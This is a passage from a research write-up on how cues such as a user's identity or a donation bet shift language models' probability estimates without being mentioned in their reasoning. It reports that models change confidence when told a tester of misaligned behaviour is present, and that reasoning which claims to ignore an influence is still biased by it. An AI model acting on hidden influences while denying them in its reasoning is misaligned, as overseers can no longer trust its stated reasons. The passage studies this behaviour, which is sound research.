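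These mentions are too rare to explain the shifts. For the 2.4% of trials with either kind of mention to produce an average shift of 1.4 points, confidence in those trials would have to fall by about 60 points, which is impossible on an adjusted scale that runs from 50% to 100%. The search could have missed some mentions, because only summaries of Claude's reasoning are available. The run without any reasoning is stronger evidence, because 80–83% of the average shift for well-known AI people remained, so most of the effect doesn't depend on written reasoning.

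Stating the user's expertise affects confidence differently from naming a real person. When the prompt said that an unknown person tests Claude for misaligned behavior, confidence fell by 3.8 points, and for some identities the model discussed being tested in nearly half of its answers. Without reasoning, confidence shifted by only 1.7 points. A researcher who replaces real names with job descriptions may therefore be studying a different mechanism.

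Older models mentioned the user far more often than newer ones. In the comparison with Askell, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 30% of the time, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the newer models, at 63%.

The same thing happens with influences other than the user's identity. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. One version of the prompt said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and another said the user would donate if it was below. The threshold was the model's median estimate when the prompt didn't mention a donation, so an unaffected model's estimate should lead to a donation half the time.

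A single estimate can't show whether the bet influenced it, because the model might have given that number anyway. But the share of affected answers follows from the totals:

$$\text{share affected} = \frac{p_{\text{bet}} - p_{\text{no bet}}}{1 - p_{\text{no bet}}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side. If 90% land there instead of 50%, the bet must have changed at least the equivalent of 80% of the answers, which is about the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.6 it was 16%. Betley and colleagues then attributed as much of this influence as possible to answers whose reasoning admitted it. For the Claude models, a large share was still left over for answers whose reasoning claimed to ignore the bet.

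A follow-up, *counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour*, measured the bet's influence in individual conversations. Its author cut Qwen3.5's reasoning at several points and had the model continue it 25 times with the original bet, with the causes swapped and with no bet. A fifth of the way through the reasoning, 88% of the bias was already present, usually before the model had written any estimate. Reasoning that denied the influence was only slightly less biased than reasoning that admitted it. When asked afterwards whether the bet had mattered, the model said yes in 8% of cases, and its answers were unrelated to the measured influence. The giraffe task is artificial, but it would be just as simple to run the experiment by swapping a user's name partway through the reasoning.

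### Searching for unmentioned factors automatically

In all these experiments, people decided which factor to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice for hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal tone. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. If $b$ decisions flip in favor of the feature and $c$ flip against it, McNemar's test uses

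$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

which is large when the flips mostly go one way. The search applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of features and discards any feature that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

Across seven models, the search found effects of 1.5 to 6 points. The significant effects of gender and ethnicity all favored women and minorities. The search also found effects that earlier audits had not tested for, including those of Spanish fluency in hiring and formal writing in loan applications. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the search detected 85% of the planted biases.

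However, the 30% rule may label too many factors as hidden. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision flipped. The published p-value implies about 355 flips among 2,500 applications, roughly 224 in favor and 131 against. If random variation caused equal numbers of flips in each direction, religion caused only about 93. Claude cited religion in 44 pairs, and if all 44 were among those 93, it cited religion in nearly half of the decisions that religion changed. Rerunning each version of the applications unchanged would show how many flips are random.

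Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that an unmentioned factor may still be legitimate, and that the search finds only factors the proposing model suggests. A model that reads 30 loan applications will probably suggest ethnicity or tone, but not a specific person such as Amanda Askell. Researchers can add their own suggestions, and would have to do so to find effects this concentrated.

Removing the name may not remove the cue either, because a model might recognize the user's writing style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models can name an author from writing style. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time but averaged 43% confidence, so a model might also mistake a user for somebody else.

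### Turning the shift into an outcome test

These figures are shifts, not errors, so they don't show that Claude's answers are worse for well-known researchers. For the solving task, the outcomes are easy to define because the exam has an answer key. A researcher would ask for the probability $p$, have the model attempt the same question in a separate conversation with the same user, and set $Y = 1$ if the answer is correct. The regression is then

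$$Y_{ij} - p_{ij} = a_j + bZ_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

with $Z = 1$ for well-known AI people, $Z = 0$ for the general population, a constant $a_j$ for each question and a lasting effect $u_i$ for each person.

Suppose Claude gives ordinary users an average of 30% and well-known people 28.5%, and solves 20% of the questions for ordinary users. The result depends on how many it solves for the others:

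| Solved for well-known people | Average error, ordinary users | Average error, well-known people | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 points | −8.5 points | +1.5 points |
| 18.5% | −10 points | −10 points | 0 |
| 21.5% | −10 points | −7 points | +3 points |

In the first row, the identity affects only Claude's estimate. In the second, Claude does worse for well-known people, and its estimates correctly reflect that. In the third, it does better for them but reports less confidence, which could happen if it puts more thought into their questions.

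Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used this procedure without the user's identity. They asked models for their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks, ran the tasks separately, and found that every model was overconfident. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem because Claude sometimes ignored the instruction and started on the exam question. About 3% of their trials produced no usable estimate. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that confidence is generally better calibrated after a model has answered, so if Claude does more of the work in advance for some users, those users may get better estimates.

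More recent models are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on two sets of computer tasks by 13 and 15 points. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 62% chance on 87 open mathematical conjectures but resolved only nine.

With an overconfident model, a lower estimate can be an improvement. Adding the same shift $\delta$ to every probability changes the Brier score by

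$$2\delta\,E[p - Y] + \delta^2.$$

If Claude were overconfident by 13 points on the exam questions, a shift of −1.5 points would lower the score by 0.0037, so well-known researchers would get slightly better forecasts than everyone else. The shift would make forecasts worse on average only if Claude's overconfidence were below 0.75 points. Either way, $b$ would differ from zero in the first row of the table, because the user's identity would still predict the errors.

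If the researcher assumes that the user's identity can't affect whether Claude solves a problem, one set of attempts is enough for everyone, and $b$ is the shift with its sign reversed. Testing that assumption takes many more attempts. Suppose the variance of success on repeated attempts at the same question averages 0.10. With 70 people in each group and 100 questions, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 0.53 points. Those 14,000 attempts at very hard problems give 80% power to detect a difference of 1.5 points on these questions.

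The behavior task is harder to score because someone would have to run Claude as a working agent in each dilemma and record what it does. The user's identity might also be relevant to this task, because if Claude acts differently when the user is a safety researcher, it should report a different probability to that user.
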